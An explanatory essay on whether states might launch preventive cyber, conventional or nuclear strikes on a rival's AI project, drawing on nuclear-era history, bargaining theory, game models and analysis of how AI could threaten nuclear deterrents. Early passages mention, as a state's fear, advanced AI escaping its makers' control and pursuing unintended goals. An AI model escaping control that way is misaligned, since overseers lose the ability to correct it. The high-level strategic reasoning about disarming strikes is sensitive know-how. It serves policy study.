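# Preventive cyber and nuclear strikes against a rival's AI project

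## The question and where it came from

A preventive strike on an AI project is an attack by one state on another's effort to build advanced artificial intelligence, meant to stop that effort before it changes the balance of power. The attacker might corrupt the project's software remotely, fire missiles at its data centres or, at the extreme, use a nuclear weapon.

In a typical case, a private company trains a system, without announcing it, that begins to do the work of its own AI researchers. The system proposes experiments and writes the code for them, and each version helps to build a better one. A foreign intelligence service hears of this, perhaps from an employee or intercepted messages. The service cannot tell whether the system works as well as its makers believe, and the company's own government may know little more. The foreign government still has to decide whether to wait, speed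 up its own programme, negotiate, or attack while an attack might still help. The leader is the party that others think is ahead in AI, which here is the company or the state that hosts it. The rival is the state deciding whether to attack.

How much a state has to fear from a rival's AI project depends on how capable the AI could become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. The move from AGI to superintelligence might be quick if there is an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress once AI does most AI research. The statistician I. J. Good described that possibility in 1965.

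A rival can be moved to attack by fear of domination or fear of losing control of AI. If it fears domination, it worries that the leading state's AI will work and that the leading state will use it to disarm or coerce everyone else. If it fears loss of control, it worries that the AI will escape its makers' control and harm everyone, including the rival. Proving that the system is obedient and secure reduces the fear of an accident but increases the fear of domination, because a state bent on conquest would want an obedient superintelligence. Admitting to trouble with the system has the opposite effect. A state that fears only domination might feel safe if it had the same technology, but a second project as hazardous as the first would not help a state that fears an accident.

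### Preventive and pre-emptive strikes

A preventive strike aims to stop a future shift in power when no attack by the other side is imminent, whereas a pre-emptive strike aims to forestall an attack that the striker believes is imminent. A government that pre-empts expects war within hours or days even if it holds back, and wants to strike first. A government that strikes preventively could have peace tomorrow and probably next month, but it chooses war now because it expects to be unable to defend itself against the other side later.

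An attack on an AI laboratory would nearly always be preventive rather than pre-emptive, because a company training a model is not about to attack anyone. Writers on AI often call such strikes pre-emptive anyway. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on whether the United States should race to build dominant AI, describes China launching a "pre-emptive military strike" because it expects the United States to be on the cusp of such a system. No American attack is under way in that scenario, so strategists would normally call the strike preventive. The choice of word matters because governments and publics excuse pre-emption more readily, so a state that calls its strike pre-emptive makes it somewhat easier to excuse.

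### From the atomic bomb to AI

American officials faced a related choice after 1945. Only the United States had atomic bombs until the first Soviet test in 1949, and planners could see that the monopoly would end. The historian Gentile recounts that the idea of preventive war became widespread in the postwar years and influenced military planning, though leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans liked to think that their country did not start fights. Gentile describes the idea as hitting an enemy once it appeared to threaten the nation with strategic air attack, a definition broad enough to cover both prevention and pre-emption.

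Americans kept talking about preventive war after the United States lost its atomic monopoly. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, suggested that the country consider "a war of aggression for peace". Time's *Background For War* reported that the phrase stuck even with people it horrified. The Air Force suspended Major General Orvil A. Anderson for a proposal that he said he needed only an order to carry out. President Truman quieted the official discussion, but the public went on talking. Time attributed this to dread, saying that people who think they have a good chance of being A-bombed cannot help wondering whether something might prevent it.

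No US president ordered a preventive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first in a series of posts on how AI might let one actor dominate the world, says the idea never got past a strategy exercise and quotes President Eisenhower's objection that there were not enough bulldozers to clear the bodies off the streets. Soviet bombers and then intercontinental missiles narrowed the opportunity further by giving Moscow a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack.

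This history offers some comfort, since the United States had the means and the motive to attack the Soviet Union in 1950 but held back. The comfort is limited because the United States was ahead and could expect to remain a great power even if it waited. A state considering a strike on a rival's AI project would be behind, and it may expect to be helpless if it waits. But it may also have more reason to fear retaliation, because its target may already have nuclear missiles that can survive a first attack, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1950.

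Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) was an early attempt to extend the nuclear comparison to AI. Several writers had called for regulation to slow AI down and leave time to make it safe. Opponents replied that countries would compete and the rules would fail, and some pointed to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman tried to identify how the two technologies differ.

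Two years later Shulman and Armstrong took this further in the abstract of a paper on AI arms races. They saw the danger in the pace of research. A state might set up a crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to get advanced AI months or even years before anyone else. It could then start an intelligence explosion to speed up all its other work. A rival only months behind could then be many generations behind in technology. A gap that wide might allow the leader to disarm nuclear-armed rivals safely, which a lead of one generation probably would not. They did not think that drones and other automated weapons would upset the balance between leading militaries, because a state slightly behind can deter with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

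Leads of the necessary length have been common. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union needed extensive espionage inside the Manhattan Project to test its bomb only four years after the United States.

Shulman and Armstrong also described the second fear. An AI accident would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go to the winner, so each competitor has a reason to give up some safety for speed. The states that estimated the risk as lowest, or were most careless about it, would tend to take the lead. They inferred that states have more to gain from an AI treaty than from nuclear treaties, but that an AI treaty would be harder to reach. The main obstacle is verification, which means checking that another state is keeping the agreement. A bomb programme needs rare materials and large, recognisable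 equipment, whereas AI research needs skilled people and computers. A state that cheated in secret might also become too strong to punish.

The 2011 abstract does not mention attacking a rival's project, but its premises lead to that idea. If a lead of a few months can be decisive, nobody can verify compliance with a treaty, and punishment comes too late, then rivals can act only before the leader succeeds.

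In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the feared outcome its usual name, a decisive strategic advantage. A project has one if it is superior enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Bostrom used an example to show how a modest lead could grow into such an advantage. Suppose an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than all outside researchers together, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence while its nearest follower was still three months short of the point where progress accelerates. Bostrom estimated that the second superpower trailed the first by between one and sixty months in six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the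 satellite. It remains disputed whether AI progress would accelerate so sharply and whether military power would follow.

People can disagree about whether a given lead is decisive. In an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter (KatjaGrace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one reader proposed the United States of 1945 as an example, since it could have bombed Soviet cities with the few weapons it had and built more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another reader doubted this because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and the loss of a few cities might only have pushed Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. A government that believes it sees such a lead forming abroad has to act on one view or the other.

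The leader could alarm its rivals even if it does not want an empire. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, coined the term "pivotal act" for halting all competing projects, which might be unsafe, by using an AI that reliably does what its makers intend. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* defines decisive advantage similarly, as the ability and plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. Even if the leader did this with good motives, the rival would lose control of its own future, and it has no good way to check those motives in advance.

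Bostrom's book also considered an attack on a rival's project. He wrote that a powerful state that could not acquire a foreign project by theft, bribery or threats might destroy it, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. In a winner-takes-all race, a laggard might launch a desperate strike before it lost, and the leader, foreseeing this, might strike first. The laggard's strike would be preventive and the leader's pre-emptive. Bostrom added that even a "surgical" strike on the project alone could set off a larger war, and might not be feasible if the host had taken precautions.

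Readers of LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place, soon asked whether secrecy makes such attacks more likely. They were responding to *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a post from 2018 or earlier. It argued that OpenAI, which then planned to publish its research, was making a race with the laboratory DeepMind more likely and helping less careful groups catch up. One commenter gave several arguments for openness, including that it lowers the chance of an arms race, "depending upon psychology of the participants", and of "black ops" against the team. The commenter said that if they thought others were secretly developing a breakthrough, they would distrust them and start a secret project of their own, or try to sabotage the others' work and steal their technology, or both. Once the research is public, they added, there is "little benefit to neutralizing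 your team of safety researchers". They said they were torn on the question.

This is one person's guess about covert action against a small team, and the commenter did not mention governments or missiles. The comment claims that secrecy breeds suspicion and, separately, that it makes the team a bottleneck, so an attacker who removes the team also removes the work. Publication removes that bottleneck only where knowledge is the scarce resource. If a project's lead depends on compute (the chips and electricity used to train and run AI), it could publish all its code and still be worth attacking.

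Another reader objected that giving the technology away would turn every country with a university computer science department into a potential belligerent. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), found that the effect of openness depends on what a developer is open about. Openness about safety measures and goals looked beneficial. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race so close that the winner would have no time for any safety method that slows development.

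Bostrom's 2014 book discusses attacking a rival's project in a few sentences. The idea became a central subject in 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper predicts that states will sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance, and it bases a theory of deterrence on that prediction, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

### Why the question is live in December 2026

Much of the case of the secretive company is now true of the industry. The leading laboratories are private companies that hold stronger models than the ones they release, so a foreign analyst can't measure their best models by testing the public ones. AI also does a growing share of these companies' research. Humans still supervise that work, so it is some distance from an intelligence explosion, but a government that waits for proof of one may get it too late to act.

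Several things have to happen before that situation leads to a strike, and any of them might not. The project has to succeed, or appear to, and the rival has to detect it. The rival's leaders then have to believe that what their spies found will soon bring domination or disaster. They have to choose a means, from a hidden intrusion into the project's computers up to a nuclear weapon, and expect it to work. Before acting, they also have to guess whether the leading state and its allies would go to war over a wrecked data centre or let the matter end there.

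The project's actual success is the only part of the chain that isn't necessary for an attack. A foreign government might attack a failing project that it believes is succeeding, but it won't attack a working one that it hasn't noticed or doesn't take seriously. Bostrom pointed out that the Manhattan Project moved quickly partly because the Allies mistakenly believed that Germany might be close to a bomb.

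## Why fear of losing power can make an attack seem rational

A government that expects a foreign AI project to succeed could make a deal instead of attacking it. War kills people and destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement should leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states still fail to find one.

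In Fearon's example, two states must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each ($50 less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B the fractions a and b of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b. A costlier war therefore leaves more room for a deal.

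Several familiar explanations of war are incomplete because they don't explain why the states didn't make a deal instead. A government may expect to gain more from war than it loses, but a deal could give it the gain without the loss. A declining state may fear a rising one, but the rising state doesn't want a war while it is still weak and could offer concessions to avoid it. Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational states miss such deals. Each may know things that the other doesn't and have reason to lie about them, or one of them may be unable to bind itself to keep the deal, which is called the commitment problem.

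Fearon was less convinced by a third reason, that some prizes can't be divided. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that this is a form of the commitment problem. Two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize if they trusted the loser to accept the result.

### Private information

Suppose that each state in Fearon's example is certain it would win. Each now values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them $80. Something similar happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much their own army had improved. Sharing this might have won them a better offer, but the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how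 Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Russia kept refusing to compromise until Japan attacked.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. A state can learn a good deal about a rival's tanks from satellite images and can estimate a data centre's capacity in much the same way. It is far harder to tell from outside which algorithms run there or how capable the resulting AI is. Delaney thinks that a few well-placed spies would reduce this uncertainty, and that uncertainty on the whole makes war more likely.

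Better information can also make an attack more likely. Powell objected that the standard models, in which states fight only because they are uncertain, give a strange account of 1939. Britain and France made a series of concessions while unsure what would satisfy Hitler. As Britain learned more, it became more confident that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. A government that learns how well a foreign AI project is going might likewise become less willing to wait.

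### The commitment problem

Powell found that two states that know everything about each other can still end up at war if power shifts far enough and fast enough.

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader and the rival are dividing benefits worth 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a tenth of those benefits, and the winner would take the rest. Each side has an even chance of winning this year, but from next year the leader's chance rises to 90% and stays there. If the rival fights now, it can expect 45 a year (half of 90). If it waits, the leader can give it all 100 this year to keep the peace. From next year, though, the leader could expect 81 a year from fighting (90% of 90), so it won't accept less, and the rival can count on at most 19. If the rival cares enough about the future, it does better by fighting now than by taking 100 this year and at most 19 a year afterward.

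Both states would be better off splitting the benefits evenly forever, at 50 a year each, than fighting for an expected 45 each. The leading state may sincerely want that split, but it can't make a believable promise to maintain it, because nothing will force it to keep its word next year.

Under Powell's general condition, war follows when power shifts between one round of bargaining and the next by more than the value that peace would save. For patient states, this reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. In the example, Δ is 0.4 and d is 0.1, so the left side is 0.36, which exceeds d, and the rival attacks. If the same rise took ten years, at 0.04 a year, the left side would be 0.036 each year, which is below d, and the leader could prevent an attack by making concessions each year. An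 AI that transformed military power over a decade would therefore be much less dangerous, in this respect, than one that did so in a few months.

The formula also rules out preventive war when the expected destruction is great enough, which matters for nuclear-armed states. If a state expects war to destroy half of everything at stake, Δ would have to be greater than 1 for an attack to be rational. A change in probability cannot be that large, so in this model the state never attacks, however much power it is about to lose. An all-out nuclear exchange could easily destroy half of what the two sides care about. A raid on a few data centres would not, so it could still be rational in this model if the attacker expects the fighting to stop there.

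Fearon points out that a declining state in these models attacks because it dreads the peace it would have to accept once the other side is stronger, whether or not it fears an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even if Russia never attacked, it would have been able to push harder in the Balkans, which threatened the stability of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a war, but nobody could have enforced the promise. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't claim that it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fear of a foreign AI project might similarly make a government reckless in a crisis over something else.

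A state that breaks a treaty normally loses trade and allies and gains a reputation for cheating. Delaney argues that a decisive strategic advantage would remove these penalties, because other countries could no longer constrain the state that had it. Whether that state kept the promises it made before the breakthrough would depend entirely on its goodwill. Delaney adds that other countries need not find foreign superintelligence unacceptable in itself. If the leading state could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave them alone, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

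How much this matters depends on how likely such an advantage is. Delaney puts the chance at over 50% if one country develops superintelligence alone. A commenter who had spent some time on the question put it below 10%, mainly because reliably destroying another state's nuclear deterrent would be so hard. A second commenter expected superintelligence to look mostly like a benign commercial product, with military uses developing gradually, as they did with computers. If the second commenter is right, power might eventually shift a long way, but never fast enough to meet Powell's condition.

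A slow shift isn't always safe, though. Powell describes another route to war, in which a state can deter its opponent but finds the cost of doing so indefinitely worse than the expected cost of fighting. He quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying far enough ahead of the Soviet Union would eventually "drive us to war", or into some form of dictatorship. A state that could keep up in AI only by spending a large part of its income every year might come to reason the same way.

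### An illustrative rule for attacking

A simple rule brings these considerations together. An attack pays, in the attacker's own estimation, when

b × s × L > C

Here b is the probability the attacker assigns to the other side being close to decisive success, s is the chance that a strike would prevent that success, L is the loss the attacker fears if it does nothing, and C is the expected harm from retaliation. The numbers below are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities.

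Suppose L is 100, s is 0.5, and the attacker sees a 20% chance of retaliation that would cause it a loss of 75, which makes C 15. Attacking is then the better choice if b is above 0.30, so the attacker may go ahead even if it thinks the project will probably fail. If there is instead a 50% chance of retaliation causing a loss of 200, C is 100 and the threshold for b is 2. No probability can be higher than 1, so no belief about the project would justify the attack.

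The attacker risks retaliation whether or not it was right about the project. If b is 0.35 and the attacker's judgement is sound, about two in three such attacks hit projects that would not have brought decisive success.

The belief b also depends on whether the project reaches superintelligence and whether superintelligence brings decisive power. Suppose a government gives a foreign project a 70% chance of reaching superintelligence alone. With Delaney's figure of at least 50% for the second step, b is at least 0.35, and attacking looks rational under the lower estimate of the damage from retaliation. With the commenter's figure of less than 10%, b is below 0.07, and attacking doesn't look rational. Two well-informed people who disagree about how vulnerable nuclear deterrents are could therefore give their governments opposite advice, and secrecy makes such disagreements harder to settle.

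Fearon would object that the rule leaves out bargaining, and it does unless L is defined as the loss that remains after the leader has made its best credible offer. If the leader can find a way to bind itself, L falls and the reason for attacking may disappear. Likewise, s should measure how much a strike reduces the danger over the long run, because a strike that delays a project by six months prevents very little if the project then restarts in a bunker.

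Whether an attack seems rational also depends on who is deciding. Powell shows that the faction in power may choose war when fighting improves its chances of keeping office, even though a settlement would be better for the country as a whole. A ruling party that expected to lose power under foreign domination might see its own removal as a total loss, though many of its citizens would disagree.

#### When leaders fear for the nation's survival

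Some leaders might regard domination as the end of the nation, which would make L very large. With L at 1,000, s at 0.5 and C still at 100, the threshold for b falls to 0.20. But a government that counts the end of the nation as a loss of 1,000 has to use the same figure for a nuclear reply that destroys it. A 50% chance of that reply raises C to 500 and the threshold to 1, so again no belief is strong enough to justify an attack.

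That last step is slightly wrong, because a country can be destroyed only once. If the foreign project was going to ruin the country anyway, retaliation adds no further loss. It is better to compare the chances of survival directly. Suppose a government is 80% sure of ruin if it waits, which leaves it a 20% chance of surviving. If it strikes, it has a 50% chance of stopping the project, so the danger from the project falls to 40%. It also has a 50% chance of being annihilated in retaliation. Its chance of surviving both is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, which is still poor but better than its chance if it waits. With the same 50% chances of stopping the project and of annihilation, striking improves the chance of survival whenever b, the probability of ruin from waiting, is above two thirds.

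The result depends on treating domination as just as bad as annihilation. If the government considers domination only half as bad, waiting is better even if it is certain to lead to domination. Most people would presumably rather live under a foreign power than die in a nuclear war, although their leaders might not. Calling a rival's AI an "existential" threat blurs the difference between domination and annihilation, and in a crisis that difference could determine whether an attack looks sensible.

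### Which state would attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined how these pressures might develop. RAND, an American public policy research organisation, published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Burdette and Demelash assumed that technical progress would continue and examined how it would affect international stability.

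Burdette and Demelash base their analysis on four variables:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how effective the various preventive strategies would be
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable, either as war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

The first three correspond fairly closely to the quantities in the rule above. The fourth helps determine L. A state that expects to get on well with a stronger neighbour has little to lose from the neighbour's success, which is partly why Britain helped the United States build the atomic bomb instead of trying to stop it.

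Burdette and Demelash then considered three scenarios for how preventive pressure might lead to military action. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a preventive attack is more likely to be made to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one.

The low probability is easier to understand given what leaders would have to believe for the danger to be high. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025) quotes the study's finding that the odds are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The odds rise further if leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. They would also have to believe that an attack would work and would not start a general war that left them just as badly off. If advanced AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states that are behind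 may feel they have time to catch up.

This is an unquantified political judgement. It also rests on what leaders believe, which can change much faster than the military balance. Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. Keeping leaders uninformed about powerful AI seems crazy, but convincing them of its importance makes them more likely to attack. The dilemma may be less severe than that, because leaders who took the technology seriously would also have more reason to negotiate over it.

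The finding about monopolies runs against the usual story, in which a desperate laggard attacks the leader. The decision rule suggests why the leader might be the more likely attacker, although an attack by either state is unlikely. The leader has a working AGI, so it doesn't need to guess whether the technology is possible or what it can do. Its AI might help it find and disable the other project, which would raise s, and might protect it from retaliation, which would lower C. A laggard has none of these advantages. However, the leader has less to fear from waiting, because losing its monopoly would usually leave it with an equal, and it has lived with equals before. The United States, for example, let its atomic monopoly end without a strike.

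*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. A state that has fallen behind could steal the technology instead of attacking, which would reduce its loss from coming second without destroying anything. Theft would do little for a state that wanted to remain the only one with AGI.

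### How a race can end in mutual sabotage

Each government tries to anticipate the other's choices, but the decision rule treats the other side's behavior as fixed. In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Philip Root models the race between the United States and China as a series of games, starting with a simple one and adding complications.

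The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma that the two states play once. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) dates the original story to work at RAND in the 1950s. In it, the police capture two partners in crime, and each must choose between staying silent and betraying the other. In Root's version, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, meaning that when both states sabotage, neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

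The payoffs in this table are illustrative and are not Root's. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from cooperation. Sabotage is better either way, and the same holds for China, so both sabotage and get 1 when they could have had 3. This result depends on how the payoffs rank, not on their size. If sabotaging a cooperative opponent yielded only 2, perhaps because the opponent was sure to retaliate, mutual cooperation would also be an equilibrium. By choosing a Prisoner's Dilemma, Root assumes that each side gains more from attacking a cooperative opponent than from cooperating. That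 is plausible if the sabotage is cheap and hard to trace, but less so if it involves missile strikes.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. The effect of the wonder weapons is the easiest to understand, since they raise both the reward for winning and the penalty for trusting the wrong opponent.

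The effect of repetition is more surprising, because repetition normally helps people cooperate. With the payoffs in the table, suppose each side cooperates until the other cheats, then sabotages forever. The cheater gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation holds as long as each side values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. If a wonder weapon raises the cheater's first payoff from 4 to 10, the required fraction rises to seven ninths. If the weapon ends the contest for good, the victim has no later round in which to punish the cheater.

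Fearon illustrated this problem with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Even if they expect to be neighbours for years, neither can rely on punishing a betrayal later, because the victim would be dead. In ordinary trade disputes and arms races, the betrayed side can still retaliate. An AI race would resemble the gunslingers' situation only if the first breakthrough were decisive.

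Fearon's bargaining model also shows how the option of striking first can make peace unstable. Suppose each state would win 70% of the time if it struck first, and each would lose the equivalent of 15% of the prize by fighting. Each then needs at least 55% of the prize to be content with peace, which adds up to 110%. Both states would still prefer some divisions to war, but they would not both stick to any of them, because at least one would always do better by attacking first. Powell connects this to shifts in power. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which makes the opponent stronger.

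Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out every workable deal. Even in July 1914, European leaders with extreme views about the benefits of moving first didn't reason that one side was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. Smaller advantages still do harm by leaving fewer workable deals and less room for mistakes. In an AI race, the size of the advantage would depend on what the victim could do afterwards. A country that had lost its data centres but kept its missiles could still destroy the attacker's data centres, so the attacker might gain little by going first.

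In the last step, Root adds risks both countries share: misuse of AI, its spread to other parties, and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. These risks build up over time, and Root finds that they could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

That hopeful result is sensitive to the payoffs in the table. Suppose that hostility between the two states raises the risk of a catastrophe, and that this lowers both states' payoffs by 2 whenever either one commits sabotage. Sabotaging a cooperative opponent now yields 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual sabotage remains one as well, because a state facing a saboteur gets −2 if it cooperates and −1 if it sabotages in return. Each side will cooperate only if it trusts the other to do so. If the reduction is only 0.5, sabotage is still the better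 choice in every case.

Now suppose that the danger accumulates, so that each state's sabotage adds a cost of 2 to both sides. If both commit sabotage, each bears a cost of 4 and ends up with −3. A state that holds back while the other commits sabotage gets −2, which is better. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so the dilemma disappears. This modest change in how the risks add up removes the need for trust, and nobody knows which version of the game is closer to the truth.

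All of these versions assume that sabotage makes a catastrophe more likely, as it would if the victim responded by hiding its work, cutting corners on safety and hurrying to finish. But a government might think that the danger comes mainly from the other side's project, and that it could shut the project down without losing much itself. That government would expect sabotage to reduce the shared risk, and the more it feared an AI catastrophe, the stronger its case for attacking would seem.

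## Whether AI could bring decisive advantage, and whether leaders would believe it

A country's AI project could succeed completely and still not enable it to disarm a nuclear power. Rivals might attack the project anyway if their leaders believed it would give the country that ability. Specialists have argued at length about what AI could do to nuclear forces, but it is harder to study what governments would believe.

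In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that a country that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are, and can resist threats over anything it considers vital. To overcome this deterrent, the country leading in AI would have to destroy the other's nuclear weapons before anyone could fire them, or build a near-perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely, even with superintelligence.

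### Ways to disarm a nuclear power

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help a searcher combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that detects surface wakes. The submarines' owner could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would need to find every submarine.

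AI looks more useful for finding mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry missiles. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. A system trained on such pictures could shrink the area that an attacker has to search and bombard. But Lalwani points out that the defender can hang netting over roads and build dummy trucks, neither of which requires good AI.

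The attacker could instead try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on nuclear command systems the most plausible way for AI to matter, and the hardest to assess. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate if the country no longer exists. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leadership was dead. Fearon adds that cutting communications would only delay retaliation unless the attacker destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government before the links were restored.

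Missile defence is harder still. A defender has less than 30 minutes to track and hit what may be hundreds of missiles, travelling at 20 times the speed of sound among cheap decoys. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city or carried to a port by an underwater drone. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, and Fearon thinks this is partly because it worries about American missile defence.

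North Korea is a counterexample to some people's view that AI will instead bring dominance through economic growth. It has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a contest between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The winner is often the side that cares more about the outcome, which may not be the richer side. Growth would still help a state seize marginal territory, and it could pay for the satellites and interceptors needed for a disarming strike.

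### A strike that nobody can rehearse

The attacker would have to hit submarines, trucks, silos and bombers at nearly the same time. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37%. For a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95% per launcher.

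One flaw in the tracking system could make many attacks fail together, so real outcomes would not be independent. For the same average success rate, this makes both a perfect strike and a disastrous one more likely than the calculation suggests. The attacker would have no safe way to find such a flaw beforehand. As Winter-Levy explains, nobody can practise destroying another country's real submarines, and testing malware on its real command network could look like the start of a war. The attacker would have to practise on a simulation built from limited knowledge of some of the world's most secret systems. AI might improve the simulation, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell an improved forecast from a badly misleading one.

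Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that the system had identified every decoy, and then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. A rival worried about an American breakthrough should therefore consider whether American leaders would trust their own AI enough to launch such an attack, though relying on their doubts would be very risky.

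Winter-Levy describes a long dispute among strategists over whether a first strike must destroy all of a rival's weapons to be worthwhile. The dominant academic view is that destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long favoured "damage limitation", on the reasoning that losing two cities is much less bad than losing 20. A rival that took this policy seriously could feel threatened well before it lost its deterrent.

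### What a large lead might change

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike has been unaffordable rather than impossible. On this account, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then buy enough radar satellites to watch the oceans and roads, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can outbuild the defence. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the advantage reverses. The rival could then be unable to afford a response, even if it saw what was happening.

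The tenfold saving is hard to derive from Pimpale's figures. Two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration and sales, and 31–51% on production. If AI did all the research, development, administration and sales work for free, their costs would fall to roughly a third to a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, production would have to become far cheaper too. Pimpale thinks it could, because design and testing account for most of the price of many components. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

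Decoys could also undo the saving. If a $1 million missile releases 20 convincing decoys, the leader needs 21 of the cheap interceptors, which cost $2.1 million in total, unless it can hit the missile before the decoys separate.

Pimpale's case is stronger where it combines the routes. Suppose the attacker in the example above also has a missile defence that stops 90% of the missiles launched at it. Without a first strike, about ten of the 100 missiles would get through, which would be a catastrophe. After a first strike with a 99% success rate, the defence raises the chance that nothing gets through from 37% to about 90%. Showing that each system is inadequate by itself therefore doesn't show that they are inadequate together. Even with both, the attacker would be accepting about a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city.

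A good deal depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage compared with how fast other states adapt, a comparison Winter-Levy makes. If other states adapt more slowly, their deterrents are exposed for periods. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, but the episode shows that a state can be slow to protect something it values highly.

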